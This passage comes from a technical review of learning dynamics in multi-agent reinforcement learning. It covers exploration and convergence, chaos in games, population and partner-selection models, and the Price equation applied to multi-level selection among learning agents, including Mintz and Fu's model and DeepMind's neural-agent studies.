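Neither agent's gain depends on its own policy, so the gains F and G do not appear. Without exploration, the area therefore stays constant in every game. This conservation of volume keeps policies from closing in on a mixed equilibrium, as the previous section explained. With exploration, the area always shrinks. If both temperatures are 0.05, it halves about every 7 units of time. For agents with n actions each, the corresponding volume shrinks at the rate (T₁ + T₂)(n − 1).

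In two-action games, this shrinking rules out lasting cycles. Motion around a closed loop would carry the region inside the loop onto itself, leaving its area unchanged, which is impossible if every area shrinks. In a plane, policies must then settle at a rest point. Kianercy and Galstyan use this argument to show that policies settle in any two-action game if both agents explore, however little. They suggest that an earlier report of permanent cycles among such learners mistook slow convergence for cycling. A simulation runs for a limited time, so it can't distinguish a slow spiral from a true cycle.

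Learners in Matching Pennies settle at the equilibrium itself, because the entropy term does not move an even policy.

### Chaos with three actions

Two agents with three actions each have four independent probabilities between them, so their policies can follow more complicated paths. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors with learners that follow the replicator equation without exploration. They varied what each player receives for a tie. In some zero-sum versions, where one player gains from ties exactly what the other loses, some starting policies lead to regular paths and others to chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. Nobody can then predict the policies far ahead, even though the equation contains no randomness.

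Volume is still constant in these games, but this does not rule out chaos, because a patch can stretch in one direction while it shrinks in another. In more than two dimensions, shrinking volume does not rule out chaos either. The proof for two-action games therefore does not apply to rock-paper-scissors.

For zero-sum games, a different argument takes its place. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, consider networks of agents in which each agent uses one policy against all its neighbours and all the payoffs, with suitable weights, add up to zero. They measure how far the current policies x are from a rest point p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖x) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ), which is zero only when the two are equal. For two agents in an ordinary zero-sum game with the same temperature T, the sum of their divergences changes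 at this rate:

dD/dt = −T [D(p‖x) + D(x‖p)]

The payoffs cancel out of this formula because they add up to zero. Every remaining term pulls the policies towards the rest point, at least as fast as exp(−Tt). So if all agents explore, there is only one rest point with all actions in use, and every policy that uses all actions converges to it. This also applies to Sato, Akiyama and Farmer's zero-sum games, so any constant amount of exploration by both players removes the chaos. In networks, all agents have to explore, and Leonardos and colleagues describe cases in which the policies keep cycling because some agents do not.

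The theorem applies to the equation and doesn't guarantee that learners with noisy updates converge, as Bauer and colleagues showed in tests on larger versions of rock-paper-scissors.

### Games in which actions change the situation

So far, the agents have played the same game at every step. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) studies games with several states, in which the agents' actions determine both their rewards and the next state. The agents use an actor-critic method. The critic estimates the future reward to expect from each state, and the actor changes the policy according to whether an action turned out better or worse than this estimate. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

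Geng and colleagues assume that agents collect many steps of experience before each update, that the critic learns much faster than the actor, and that the agents store separate numbers for every state and action. They also average each action's updates over the times the agent took it, so that the agent does not learn more slowly about actions it rarely takes. Under these assumptions, they obtain a selection-mutation equation for each agent in each state, so two agents in a game with two states correspond to four interacting populations. The fitness of an action now includes the future rewards it leads to.

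Their first game is a Matching Pennies with two states. In one state the first agent wins by matching, and in the other by differing. The state changes whenever the first agent takes its first action. Without exploration, the result depends on the discount factor:

- At γ = 0, the agents ignore the future, each state is an ordinary game of Matching Pennies, and the policies repeat the same loops.
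- At γ = 0.5, the states influence each other and the policies follow more complicated paths that never quite repeat.
- At γ = 0.95, the policies are chaotic.

In the first two cases, simulated learners stayed close to the equation's solution. At γ = 0.95 they followed it at first and then drifted away. The simulations alone could not establish whether sampling noise, a wrong equation or chaos caused the drift, so Geng and colleagues solved the equation twice without noise, from starting points 0.001 apart. These two solutions also separated. They then calculated, for many values of γ, the average rate at which neighbouring solutions separate. The rate was zero up to a critical value of γ and positive above it. When they added an entropy term, ten simulated runs from random starting points all settled at the even policy.

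Their second game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a rich and a poor state. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other agent b₁ in the rich state or b₂ in the poor state, where b₁ is larger than b₂. The agents are in the rich state after both cooperate and in the poor state after either defects. Without exploration, there are up to three stable outcomes.

| Stable outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
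| Both agents always defect | none |
| Both cooperate in the rich state and defect in the poor one | γb₁ > c |
| Both always cooperate | γ(b₁ − b₂) > c |

The second row follows from comparing the payoffs of cooperating and defecting. If both agents keep cooperating in the rich state, each earns b₁ − c at every step, for a total discounted value of (b₁ − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns b₁ once, and then both defect in the poor state and earn nothing. Cooperation is better if γb₁ is greater than c. With c = 1, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 2, this outcome is stable when γ is above 0.25, while unconditional cooperation needs a γ above 0.5.

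Evolutionary game theorists call the second outcome Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. The condition has the same form as their rule for cooperation in repeated encounters, with the discount factor replacing the probability of meeting again. Simulations can show that some pairs of learners cooperate and others don't, but the equation gives the exact thresholds and shows that mutual defection remains stable however much the agents value the future.

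Exploration changed this in the example that Geng and colleagues plotted. With a moderate entropy term, all starting policies led to a mostly cooperative outcome, though with a few accidental defections. The agents chose almost at random when the term was much stronger.

### Large populations of learners

With thousands of agents, one equation per agent becomes impractical. A tempting shortcut is to write a single replicator equation for the average policy, but the earlier example of Cross learners with large steps showed that a group's average lags behind that equation once its members differ. Suppose a large number of Cross learners choose between two actions, and each agent's reward depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. Let m be the average probability of the first action, V the variance of that probability across agents, and d the amount by which the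 first action earns more. The average then changes as follows:

dm/dt = d [m(1 − m) − V]

In the extreme case, half the agents always take the first action and half never do. V is then 0.25, and the average stays at 0.5 however much better the first action is.

Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, therefore track the whole distribution of learners. Let p(x, t) be the density of agents with policy x at time t. Agents enter or leave a small range of policies only by learning, so the density changes as follows:

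∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x [p · dx/dt]

Here dx/dt is the learning equation of a single agent, which for Cross learners is the replicator equation. For Q-learners, the density is over value estimates instead of policies. Physicists use the same kind of equation for a fluid that is neither created nor destroyed. Hu and colleagues compared the population equation with 100 simulations of 1,000 agents for Cross learning, Q-learning and gradient ascent, and it described the average behaviour well in several games. A Cross learner that is certain of its choice never changes, so the population equation for Cross learners has countless resting states, and a simulation ends in only one of them.

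Another reason ordinary Q-learners need this approach is that their next policy depends on the level of their value estimates as well as on their current policy, as an earlier section showed. *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which ignoring the value estimates leads to the wrong prediction. Agents choose between two kinds of computer, Mac and Windows, and a Mac becomes more valuable as more agents have one. For the first ten units of time, a Mac is the better choice if more than 20% of agents choose it. After that, the threshold is 50%.

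The replicator equation for the average policy predicts that the agents quickly switch to Macs, but in all 100 simulations they ended up with Windows. The equation for the distribution of value estimates matched the simulations.

A version of the game with a fixed threshold of 20% suggests a reason. About 25% of the agents chose Macs at the start, enough to make Macs the better choice, but their share fell for about 50 steps before it rose. Hu and colleagues used their equation to explain the fall. If agents start with low estimates and prefer Windows, they get most of their experience with Windows, so their estimate for Windows rises first. In the game with the changing threshold, a similar delay could leave the share of Macs below 50% when the threshold rises. The equation also predicted that more exploration would prevent the initial fall, and simulations confirmed this. Hu and colleagues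 warn that their model is reliable for hundreds of agents or more but may be inaccurate for a few dozen.

### Choosing partners

In these population games, each agent responds to the population as a whole. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) instead studies agents that can keep or leave individual partners. Each agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. After each round, a rule decides whether it keeps its partner or meets a new one at random. After the last round, the agent uses REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, to update its probability x of cooperating. Agents are not copied or replaced.

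The policy of an agent with learning rate α changes on average as follows:

dx/dt = 2α x²(1 − x)² Δ

Δ is the difference in total reward between cooperating and defecting. The replicator equation would have x(1 − x) where this one has [x(1 − x)]², so this method moves policies in the same direction but slows down much more when x is close to 0 or 1. Russell and colleagues combine this method with an equation for the distribution of agents, similar to the one Hu and colleagues use.

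In each round, an agent gains b if its partner cooperates and gains c by defecting, whatever the partner does. Under the rule called Out-for-Tat, two partners stay together only if both cooperated. Suppose there are two rounds. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with the population's average probability. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and such partners tend to be more cooperative than average. Its next partner's expected probability of cooperating is higher by exactly the variance V of x across the population. Cooperating also costs c in each of the two rounds, which gives:

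Δ = bV − 2c

Cooperation can therefore spread only if the agents differ enough initially. If they are all alike, V is zero, and leaving a bad partner doesn't help because the next one is just as bad. If half of the agents cooperate 20% of the time and half 80%, V is 0.09 and b must be more than 22 times c. The variance of a probability is never above 0.25, so with two rounds b must be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues mention only the weaker requirement that it exceed four times c. In longer episodes b can be smaller relative to c, because a good partnership brings benefits for more rounds.

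The formula is the same for the opposite rule, under which partners stay together only if both defected. An agent that defects then risks keeping a defector as its partner, which reduces its reward as much as losing a cooperator would under Out-for-Tat. If partners always stay together or always separate, an agent's action doesn't affect whom it meets next, and the whole population moves towards defection.

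Earlier simulations had shown that partner selection can lead to cooperation. The equations show that variance is the reason, and that a rule which seems to reward defectors works equally well over two rounds. Russell and colleagues also prove that when Δ is positive at the start, cooperation increases, but not to the point where the whole population always cooperates. They extended the equations to include the randomness of actions and partners, and report that simulated learners followed this version closely.

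## When learning agents undergo multi-level selection

Mintz and Fu infer multi-level selection from the equation for a single learner. The inference needs three conditions:

1. Learning inside an agent is selection among its actions.
2. Agents that earn more leave more copies.
3. A copy inherits something that affects how much it earns.

If all of these conditions hold, selection acts on actions inside each agent and on agents inside a population. The learners in the previous section are only coupled populations, because none of them leaves copies.

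### Levels in biology and levels in learners

In biology, the levels are usually individuals and groups. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) models competition among groups made up of cooperators and cheaters. Selection among individuals favours cheating because cheaters reproduce faster than cooperators, but competition among groups can favour cooperation because it benefits the population as a whole.

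Mintz and Fu move both levels down one step, so actions take the place of individuals and agents take the place of groups. A group of agents playing a game together would be a third level, and it would matter for selection only if groups differed in how many copies their members left.

Damuth and Heisler pointed out in 1988 that biologists use "multi-level selection" in two senses. Some study how a trait spreads among individuals, and define a group's fitness as the average fitness of its members. Others define it as the number of new groups the group produces. Traulsen and Nowak's 2006 model has features of both. Individuals reproduce according to their payoffs, and a group that grows large enough can split in two, after which another group is removed to make room.

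Learning agents fit the sense of multi-level selection in which groups produce new groups. Actions don't move between agents, and when an agent reproduces, it produces a whole new agent. In Mintz and Fu's model, however, an agent's fitness depends on the average payoff of its actions, which resembles the other sense.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in the 1960s, found a general way to separate selection from other changes in a population. Applied to learning agents, let p be the probability that an agent contributes to a shared fund, and w the number of copies it leaves, scaled so that the average is one. Δp is the difference between the copies' probability of contributing and the parent's. The average probability p̄ then changes by:

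Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

E is the average over agents. The covariance Cov(w, p) is the average of wp minus the product of the averages of w and p. It is positive if agents that contribute more also leave more copies. *The Price Equation Program* applies the same form to groups, where the covariance gives the change due to selection between groups and the other term gives the change within groups.

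Suppose half the agents in a population contribute with probability p = 0.8 and half with p = 0.4. Each agent plays only with copies of itself and leaves w = 0.4 + 1.5p′ − 0.5p copies, where p′ is its partner's probability of contributing. Agents with p = 0.8 leave 1.2 copies each, and those with p = 0.4 leave 0.8. The average of wp is (1.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4)/2 = 0.64. The average of w is 1 and the average of p is 0.6, so the covariance between w and p is 0.64 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.04.

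Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 whatever its partner does, so learning reduces the agent's probability of contributing. Suppose that each agent's probability falls by 0.05 before it leaves copies, and that the copies inherit the lower value. The second term is then −0.05. Selection between agents adds 0.04, so the average falls from 0.60 to 0.59. If learning lowered each probability by only 0.03, the average would rise to 0.61.

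The result also depends on who plays with whom. The next table compares this population with one in which partners meet at random.

| Partner | Copies left by the 0.8 and 0.4 agents | Selection between agents | Learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.2 and 0.8 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| A random agent | 0.9 and 1.1 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

When partners meet at random, generous and less generous agents receive the same amount on average, but the generous ones give up more. Selection between agents therefore works against generosity, as learning does, so adding a level of selection doesn't by itself favour cooperation. The review *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that cooperation evolves only if cooperators meet other cooperators often enough, whether biologists analyse it as selection among groups or as help given to relatives.

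### Learning as a level of selection

Learning counts as selection only if it has a covariance of its own, as it does for a Cross learner. Appearing in the second term of the Price equation isn't enough, because that term covers every difference between parents and copies, including damage and chance.

On average, an update multiplies the probability of an action with expected reward f by v = 1 + α(f − f̄). These growth factors average one over the policy, just as relative fitness averages one over a population. Let c be 1 for contributing and 0 for not contributing. The expected change in the probability of contributing is then the covariance between v and c across the agent's actions. Inserting it into the Price equation gives:

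Δp̄ = Cov_agents(w, p) + E_agents[w · Cov_actions(v, c)]

In *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020), a covariance counts as selection only if one of its variables is a growth factor that turns one set of proportions into another. The probabilities in a policy are proportions, so learning by Cross's rule meets this condition. Q-learning with equal updates also meets it if the expected reward is replaced by the adjusted reward, which includes a bonus for rarity.

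Gardner's derivation doesn't fit learners completely, because it assigns every offspring to exactly one parent, and actions in a policy have no parents. The analyst therefore has to choose how to assign them. This is easy for Cross's rule, where one can treat the new probability of each action as the offspring of the old one. It is harder for a learner with additive mutation, where one can describe the rise of a rare action either as faster growth, which counts as selection, or as offspring changing type, which doesn't. In a biological population, the actual births determine which description is right.

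Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, also puts one Price equation inside another, but objects to treating behaviours as units of selection because only individuals behave, reproduce and die. Borgstede criticises an earlier account by the psychologist William Baum for not fully explaining how "parent" behaviours produce "offspring" behaviours.

Borgstede's own model treats a surviving animal as its own offspring and divides its life into episodes. What an animal does varies from one episode to the next, and so does what it gets, such as food. The selection part of learning is:

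w Δb = β · Cov(b, s)

Here b is the behaviour, for example the share of time spent at one feeding site, and s is a signal that predicts reproductive success. The covariance is taken across the animal's episodes. The factor β measures how strongly the signal predicts fitness in the population. An animal that always behaves the same way has a covariance of zero, so this kind of selection can't change its behaviour.

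In this model, β connects the two levels. Animals find food rewarding because food has predicted reproductive success, so learning tends to change their behaviour in the direction natural selection favours. Artificial agents have this connection only if a programmer builds it in, because the reward and the rule for copying agents are separate choices.

Borgstede's objection limits the conclusion without affecting the algebra. Selection among an agent's actions has the right mathematical form, at least for the learning rules whose equations the earlier sections derived. Selection among agents also involves the actual copying and removal of agents.

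### Learning without copying and copying without learning

The word "evolution" often appears in studies where agents only learn. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates 200,000 agents that meet in random pairs to play games such as the Stag Hunt. Each "evolution step" is one learning step for every agent. No agent replaces another, so the agent-level covariance in the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from learning.

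Populations of this kind can still do things that a single pair of learners can't. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), selfish agents follow the gradient of their payoff against the entire population, and whether they end up cooperating can depend on how much their learning rates vary. The paper compares them with a population in which each agent always defects, always cooperates or repeats its opponent's last move. When these agents imitate more successful ones and mutations are rare, the population never settles into cooperation. Since a mixture of fast and slow learners can end up cooperating without this form of selection, cooperation in a population of learners is not evidence of selection among them.

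In other models, agents copy one another but do not learn on their own. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, describe simple robots that exchange settings with their neighbours. Each robot keeps a memory of how well it has recently done and computes a reward from it. When two robots meet, robot i becomes the teacher of robot n with this probability:

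½ (1 + tanh[a(Rᵢ − Rₙ)])

Rᵢ and Rₙ are their rewards, and a sets how much the difference between them matters. With a = 1 and a difference of 1, the better robot teaches 88% of the time. The student then copies the teacher's settings and memory. Small random changes, which Jung and colleagues call mutations, keep the robots from becoming identical.

A robot on its own would never use its reward to change its settings, which would only drift by mutation. The population learns through selection among robots, with no selection inside them. Jung and colleagues relate their model to the replicator equation and to the Moran process, a standard biological model in which one individual at a time dies and the offspring of another takes its place.

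Researchers often treat these processes as alternatives. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts models in which people copy successful neighbours with models in which they learn from their own rewards. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes natural selection and social learning as having similar dynamics to reinforcement learning, but working on populations and strategies instead of individual agents. A model of multi-level selection among learners has to include both processes.

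### What a copy inherits

Philosophers of biology distinguish interactors, whose success depends on their surroundings, from replicators, which pass on copies of themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the debate about levels of selection concerns interactors. A learning agent can be an interactor whether it passes on everything it has learned or only a setting that affects how it learns.

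The difference is large even in the small example of agents that play with copies of themselves. Suppose all the parents die after leaving copies. The table shows the new agents' average probability of contributing before they learn anything.

| What a copy starts with | Selection between agents | Change from parent to copy | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy its parent had learned | +0.04 | −0.05 | 0.59 |
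| The policy its parent started with | +0.04 | 0 | 0.64 |
| An even policy | +0.04 | −0.14 | 0.50 |

The covariance is 0.04 in every row, because the same agents leave the same numbers of copies. In the last row, the covariance has no effect on the next generation, because every copy starts at 0.5 and the average is therefore 0.5 whichever agents reproduce. A positive covariance between success and behaviour isn't enough for lasting selection.

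Inheritance of traits acquired during life, which biologists call Lamarckian, is rare in genetics but easy in a computer, where a program can copy all of an agent's stored numbers. When copies inherit learned policies, learning and selection among agents change the same quantity. This case most closely matches biological models in which individuals and groups both affect how common cooperation is.

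Even then, too much learning can stop selection among policies. If all agents have the same settings and learn until they reach the same resting policy, they no longer differ. The covariance is then zero, and it makes no difference which policy a new agent receives. Selection can act only on whatever still makes the agents learn differently.

Temperature is one such setting. Suppose half of a population of Q-learners have a temperature of 0.5 and half have a temperature of 1, and each learner chooses alone between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0. Once learning settles, the learners at 0.5 take the better action 88% of the time, and those at 1, which explore more, take it 73% of the time. If the number of copies a learner leaves is proportional to the exponential of its average reward, the learners at 0.5 leave 1.07 copies each and those at 1 leave 0.93. The average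 temperature then falls from 0.75 to about 0.73.

The second term in the Price equation is zero for temperature, because learning doesn't change an agent's temperature. Learning matters only because it determines how much each agent earns. Learning changes policies, while selection among agents changes temperatures. This can count as multi-level selection in the sense in which whole groups reproduce, but it is a weaker case than one in which both processes change the same trait.

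*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly distinguishes evolution, which changes how common replicators are, from reinforcement learning, which works on the agents that carry them. Agents that share many replicators have a reason to help one another, and how much they help should depend on how much they share. Most research on cooperation among learners instead puts agents into teams whose members cooperate fully with one another and not at all with outsiders.

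### Mintz and Fu's model

Mintz and Fu study a public goods game. Each of N agents either pays 1 to contribute or pays nothing. A reward function f turns the number of contributors into an amount that every agent receives, whether or not it contributed. An agent gains from contributing only if its contribution raises this amount by more than 1.

Mintz and Fu's simulation adds births and deaths to Q-learning. At each step, each agent dies with probability r and is replaced by the offspring of another agent. The simulation chooses the parent with probability proportional to exp(βπ), where π is the parent's average payoff so far. With β = 1, the value they mainly use, an agent is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose average payoff is lower by 1.

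The replacement rate r controls the balance between learning and selection. An agent lives for 1/r steps on average, so at r = 0.01 it has about 100 rounds to learn. In the usual Moran process, one agent dies at every step, so each agent in a group of five would have only about five rounds.

#### Results of the simulations

Mintz and Fu first ran the model without replacement. Five agents with a temperature of 0.5 played a game in which each contribution returned 0.9 to each agent, so an agent always lost 0.1 by contributing. After 500 rounds, agents that had a high learning rate and gave little weight to future rewards contributed 85% of the time. Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff in this game depends mostly on what the others do.

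Mintz and Fu's own equation gives a very different answer. With a constant disadvantage of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the probability of contributing settles at 1/(1 + exp(0.2)), or 45%. The equation requires small steps, and a high learning rate violates that condition. This weakens the inference about levels, because the equation is their evidence for selection inside an agent and some of their simulated agents do not follow it.

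Another set of runs varied the temperature and the replacement rate. As the temperature rose, agents contributed more often at first, then less often, until they chose almost at random. Replacement raised contributions at some temperatures and had little effect at others.

It is hard to tell whether selection caused this effect of replacement. All agents had the same temperature, and Mintz and Fu describe selection in these runs as acting only on strategies. But they also list a genetically determined initial strategy as future work. If new agents start with an even policy, successful agents can't pass their strategies on. Replacement could still raise contributions in a game where learning leads to defection, because every new agent would start at 50%. Choosing parents at random would test whether selection was the cause. If contributions rose just as much, it was not.

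#### Selection on temperature

The other part of the study uses equations instead of a simulation and makes clear what agents inherit. Every agent starts with an even policy and inherits only its temperature. Mintz and Fu assume that mutations are rare, so a population contains at most two temperatures, the residents' and a single mutant's. They let a group of one mutant and N − 1 residents learn until its policies stop changing. The mutant's invasion fitness is what it then earns minus what a resident earns in a group without mutants. If this is positive, they assume that the mutant's temperature spreads.

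This method separates the time scales of learning and selection. Agents finish learning before selection acts, and their payoffs during learning don't count toward fitness. Two agents that end up with the same policy are equally fit, even if one took much longer to learn it.

Mintz and Fu applied the method to three-player games. They started at a temperature of 0.05 and kept introducing a slightly higher one, up to 1, as long as it could invade. Selection raised exploration in some games, lowered it in others, and led to an intermediate temperature in still others. If each agent received more than 3 when all three contributed, selection raised exploration whenever the amount for two contributors was above a threshold. If each received less than 3, selection mostly lowered exploration. Mintz and Fu present this condition as a conjecture.

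Two examples, calculated here from their equation, show how selection can go either way. In each, two residents play with one mutant.

| Amount for 0, 1, 2 and 3 contributors | Temperature of residents and mutant | Payoff in a resident group | Mutant's payoff | Payoff if all have the mutant's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0, 5, 9.5, 10 | 0.5 and 1 | 8.57 | 9.15 | 8.27 |

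In the game with the smaller amounts, a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.5 to each agent. The residents contribute 38% of the time, mostly because they explore a lot. A mutant that explores less contributes only 27% of the time and benefits from the others' mistakes. In any game where each contribution adds the same amount, an agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do, so exploring less always increases its payoff.

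In the other game, the first two contributions are worth much more than the contributor gives up, but the third adds only 0.5. Residents on their own contribute 83% of the time. A mutant that explores more contributes only 42% of the time, but it benefits from this erratic behaviour because the residents make up for it by contributing 98% of the time.

In the game with the smaller amounts, the mutant gains at the expense of the residents, who now earn 0.13 each instead of 0.19. In the other game, the residents earn slightly more, 8.60 instead of 8.57, but the mutant gains much more. In both games, everyone earns less once the mutant's temperature has taken over. The groups are mixed, as in the earlier example with random partners, so selection among agents does not favour what is best for the group. Mintz and Fu suggest that evolutionary algorithms could help to optimise cooperation among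 learners. That would require a rule that makes more cooperative groups leave more copies.

Mintz and Fu acknowledge several limits. The equations replace the reward from each round with an average over all possible rounds, so agents with the same temperature always learn the same thing. In the simulations, chance early on can lead such agents to learn different things, and chance can also overpower selection. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds. The computation required limited the simulations that tested whether a mutant temperature takes over, though the results generally agreed with the equations. Mintz and Fu leave mutations in other learning parameters to future work.

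### Selection among neural-network agents

Two studies from DeepMind combine learning and selection in agents controlled by neural networks. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 50 agents that played in groups of five. In the game Cleanup, agents collect apples, but the apples stop growing unless some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted reservoir, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so a group that picks them too quickly ends up with fewer.

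Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and most also had a small reward network. The reward network added a bonus or penalty to the agent's own reward, based on how well each player had recently done. Agents learned from this combined reward during their lives. On a slower time scale, an evolutionary algorithm copied the more successful networks and randomly changed the weights of the reward networks. Agents also inherited learned policy weights, which Wang and colleagues call Lamarckian inheritance.

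Wang and colleagues varied how the groups formed and what selection acted on. In some runs, agents with similar records of cooperation played together. In others, all five players in a group used the same reward network, and that network's fitness was the group's total return.

| Reward network | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One for each agent | random | no better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
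| None | similar agents together | same as without a reward network in random groups |
| One for each agent | similar agents together | very high in both games |
| One shared by the group | random | as high as with similar agents together |

The pattern matches the Price example. When agents have separate reward networks and meet at random, a network that makes its owner generous mostly benefits others, so selection favours selfish networks. When similar agents play together, generous agents benefit from each other's generosity. A shared network has the same effect, because all the agents who give and all those who benefit use the same copy, so its success is the same as the group's.

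The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find others' success rewarding. In Harvest, they needed a more complex network, perhaps because they also had to discourage others from taking too many apples.

Of the studies discussed here, Wang and colleagues' is the best candidate for multi-level selection. Policy networks reproduce according to individual return and reward networks according to group return, and Wang and colleagues describe them as the lower and higher units of selection. They add that this is not the standard case, because the policy networks keep switching reward networks. In a typical biological model, individuals stay in their group for longer. The levels also differ from those in Mintz and Fu's sentence, because the lower unit is the whole policy network rather than an action. Wang and colleagues' description therefore holds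 whether or not learning inside the network resembles selection.

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues let the size of a population depend on its success. They placed 960 agents from one or more species on a set of islands. All members of a species used the same neural network. If a species earned more on one island than on others, more of its members started there in the next episode.

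Crowding forced agents to explore. In one game, agents play young clams that can settle at any time. Settling at once brings a steady reward, but settling on a distant food patch brings much more. An agent that trained alone learned to settle at once, and adding a reward for curiosity did not reliably help. On crowded islands, clams that settled too close together got nothing, so they spread out until some found the distant patches. Agents trained this way went to the patches even when they later played alone. Groups fixed at 32 agents also found the patches, but apparently less consistently.

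In another game, agents did better if each ate only one kind of plant and if others specialised in a different kind. A population split into four species of 240 members earned more than a single species of 960. Separate networks could each learn one role, while a single network had to represent both and determine which agent should take which.

Although the populations change, this is not selection among agents in the sense of the Price equation. Leibo and colleagues hold the total size of each species constant to limit computation, so growth on one island means decline on another. All members of a species also have the same network. As a result, no network ever becomes more common than another, and the covariance between a network's properties and its number of copies is exactly zero. All change in the networks comes from learning. Leibo and colleagues describe their method as "an evolutionary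 model of migration".

A species spreading over the islands does resemble a single learner. The species' policy assigns each island a probability using the same exponential formula as Boltzmann choice. The update favours islands with high returns, with a bonus of −η ln μ for an island that holds a share μ of the species. This bonus has the same form as the one in the selection-mutation equation, with η in place of the temperature. If returns stayed fixed, the species would settle into a Boltzmann distribution over the islands.

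Migration can produce selection if the members of different groups carry different traits. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, some individuals contribute fully to a public good and others contribute nothing, and groups with higher average payoffs grow at the expense of others. When a group with many contributors grows, their trait becomes more common in the whole population. Leibo and colleagues' method could have this effect only if the total size of each species could vary.

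*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) also borrows from theories of social evolution, applying inclusive fitness to groups of reinforcement learners. In biology, this measure of an individual's success also counts its effects on relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

### Whether the levels are causes

The Price equation holds for any population in which offspring have parents, so some critics regard it as bookkeeping. Gardner recounts that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to footballers' plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team", which is correct but doesn't help anyone win. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a scientific workshop report, also describes the equation as purely descriptive and of limited use outside a well-defined biological context.

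Gardner replies that the equation defines selection and was never meant as a prediction. Someone learning football does need to know that the aim is to score more goals. The definition helped biologists in a similar way. They had argued for decades about whether altruism evolves through benefits to relatives or to groups, and the equation helped show that they were often describing the same process, because both descriptions divide up the same covariance.

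This defence leaves open whether each term corresponds to a separate cause. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of research on group selection, concludes that calculating separate components does not show that separate processes produced them. One reason, given in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, is that a covariance between groups can be a by-product of selection among individuals. If strong individuals reproduce more, groups with many strong members will also do better, even if group membership has no effect on anyone.

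The same problem arises with learning agents. In the earlier example, agents that played with copies of themselves left 1.2 and 0.8 copies. Now suppose agents act alone and contributing earns 1 for the agent itself. The number of copies is then 0.4 plus the probability of contributing, which again gives 1.2 and 0.8. Selection between agents adds 0.04 in both cases, but for different reasons. The reward for an action depends on the agent's policy when agents play with their copies, but is the same for every agent when they act alone.

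A method called contextual analysis can tell these cases apart. It uses regression to estimate how success depends on an individual's own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. Applied to actions and agents, it gives the following effects:

| Situation | Effect of the action itself | Effect of the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents play with copies of themselves | −0.5 | +1.5 |
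| Agents act alone | +1 | 0 |

By this measure, selection acts on agents only when they play with copies of themselves. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, compares the two methods and explains that they can differ on what counts as group selection.

Gardner rejects contextual analysis as a theory of group selection because it measures the success of individuals and never treats the group as the thing that succeeds or fails. This objection is strong for learning agents. A simulation that removes one agent and copies another is selecting among agents, even if an agent's success is only the sum of the rewards from its actions. Contextual analysis tests only whether the agent as a whole adds anything to the success of its actions.

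Experiments test causes more directly. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes how Otsuka and Okasha interpret the terms of the Price equation by asking what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the rest alone. Biologists can rarely make such an intervention on a whole population, but anyone running a simulation can. Setting the learning rate to zero removes learning and leaves selection among agents. Choosing parents at random removes selection among agents but keeps births and deaths.

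The two effects need not be additive over many generations. If learning makes agents more alike, it leaves less variation for selection to act on, and if copies inherit learned policies, selection changes the policies from which the next agents start learning. A full test therefore needs four versions of the simulation: one with both processes, one with each process alone, and one with neither. No comparable test exists at the level of actions, because switching off selection among an agent's actions is the same as switching off its learning. An experiment can therefore show that learning matters, but not that learning is a form of selection.

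## Why neural-network policies depart from the replicator equation

The correspondence with evolution extends to problems with many states, provided that the learner keeps a table with a separate number for every action in every state. A neural network computes all its action probabilities from one set of parameters, usually trained by policy gradient. Its policy departs from the replicator equation for two unrelated reasons. Policy gradient follows a different equation even when the learner uses a table, and with shared parameters, rewards for some actions also change the probabilities of others.

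### One population for each state

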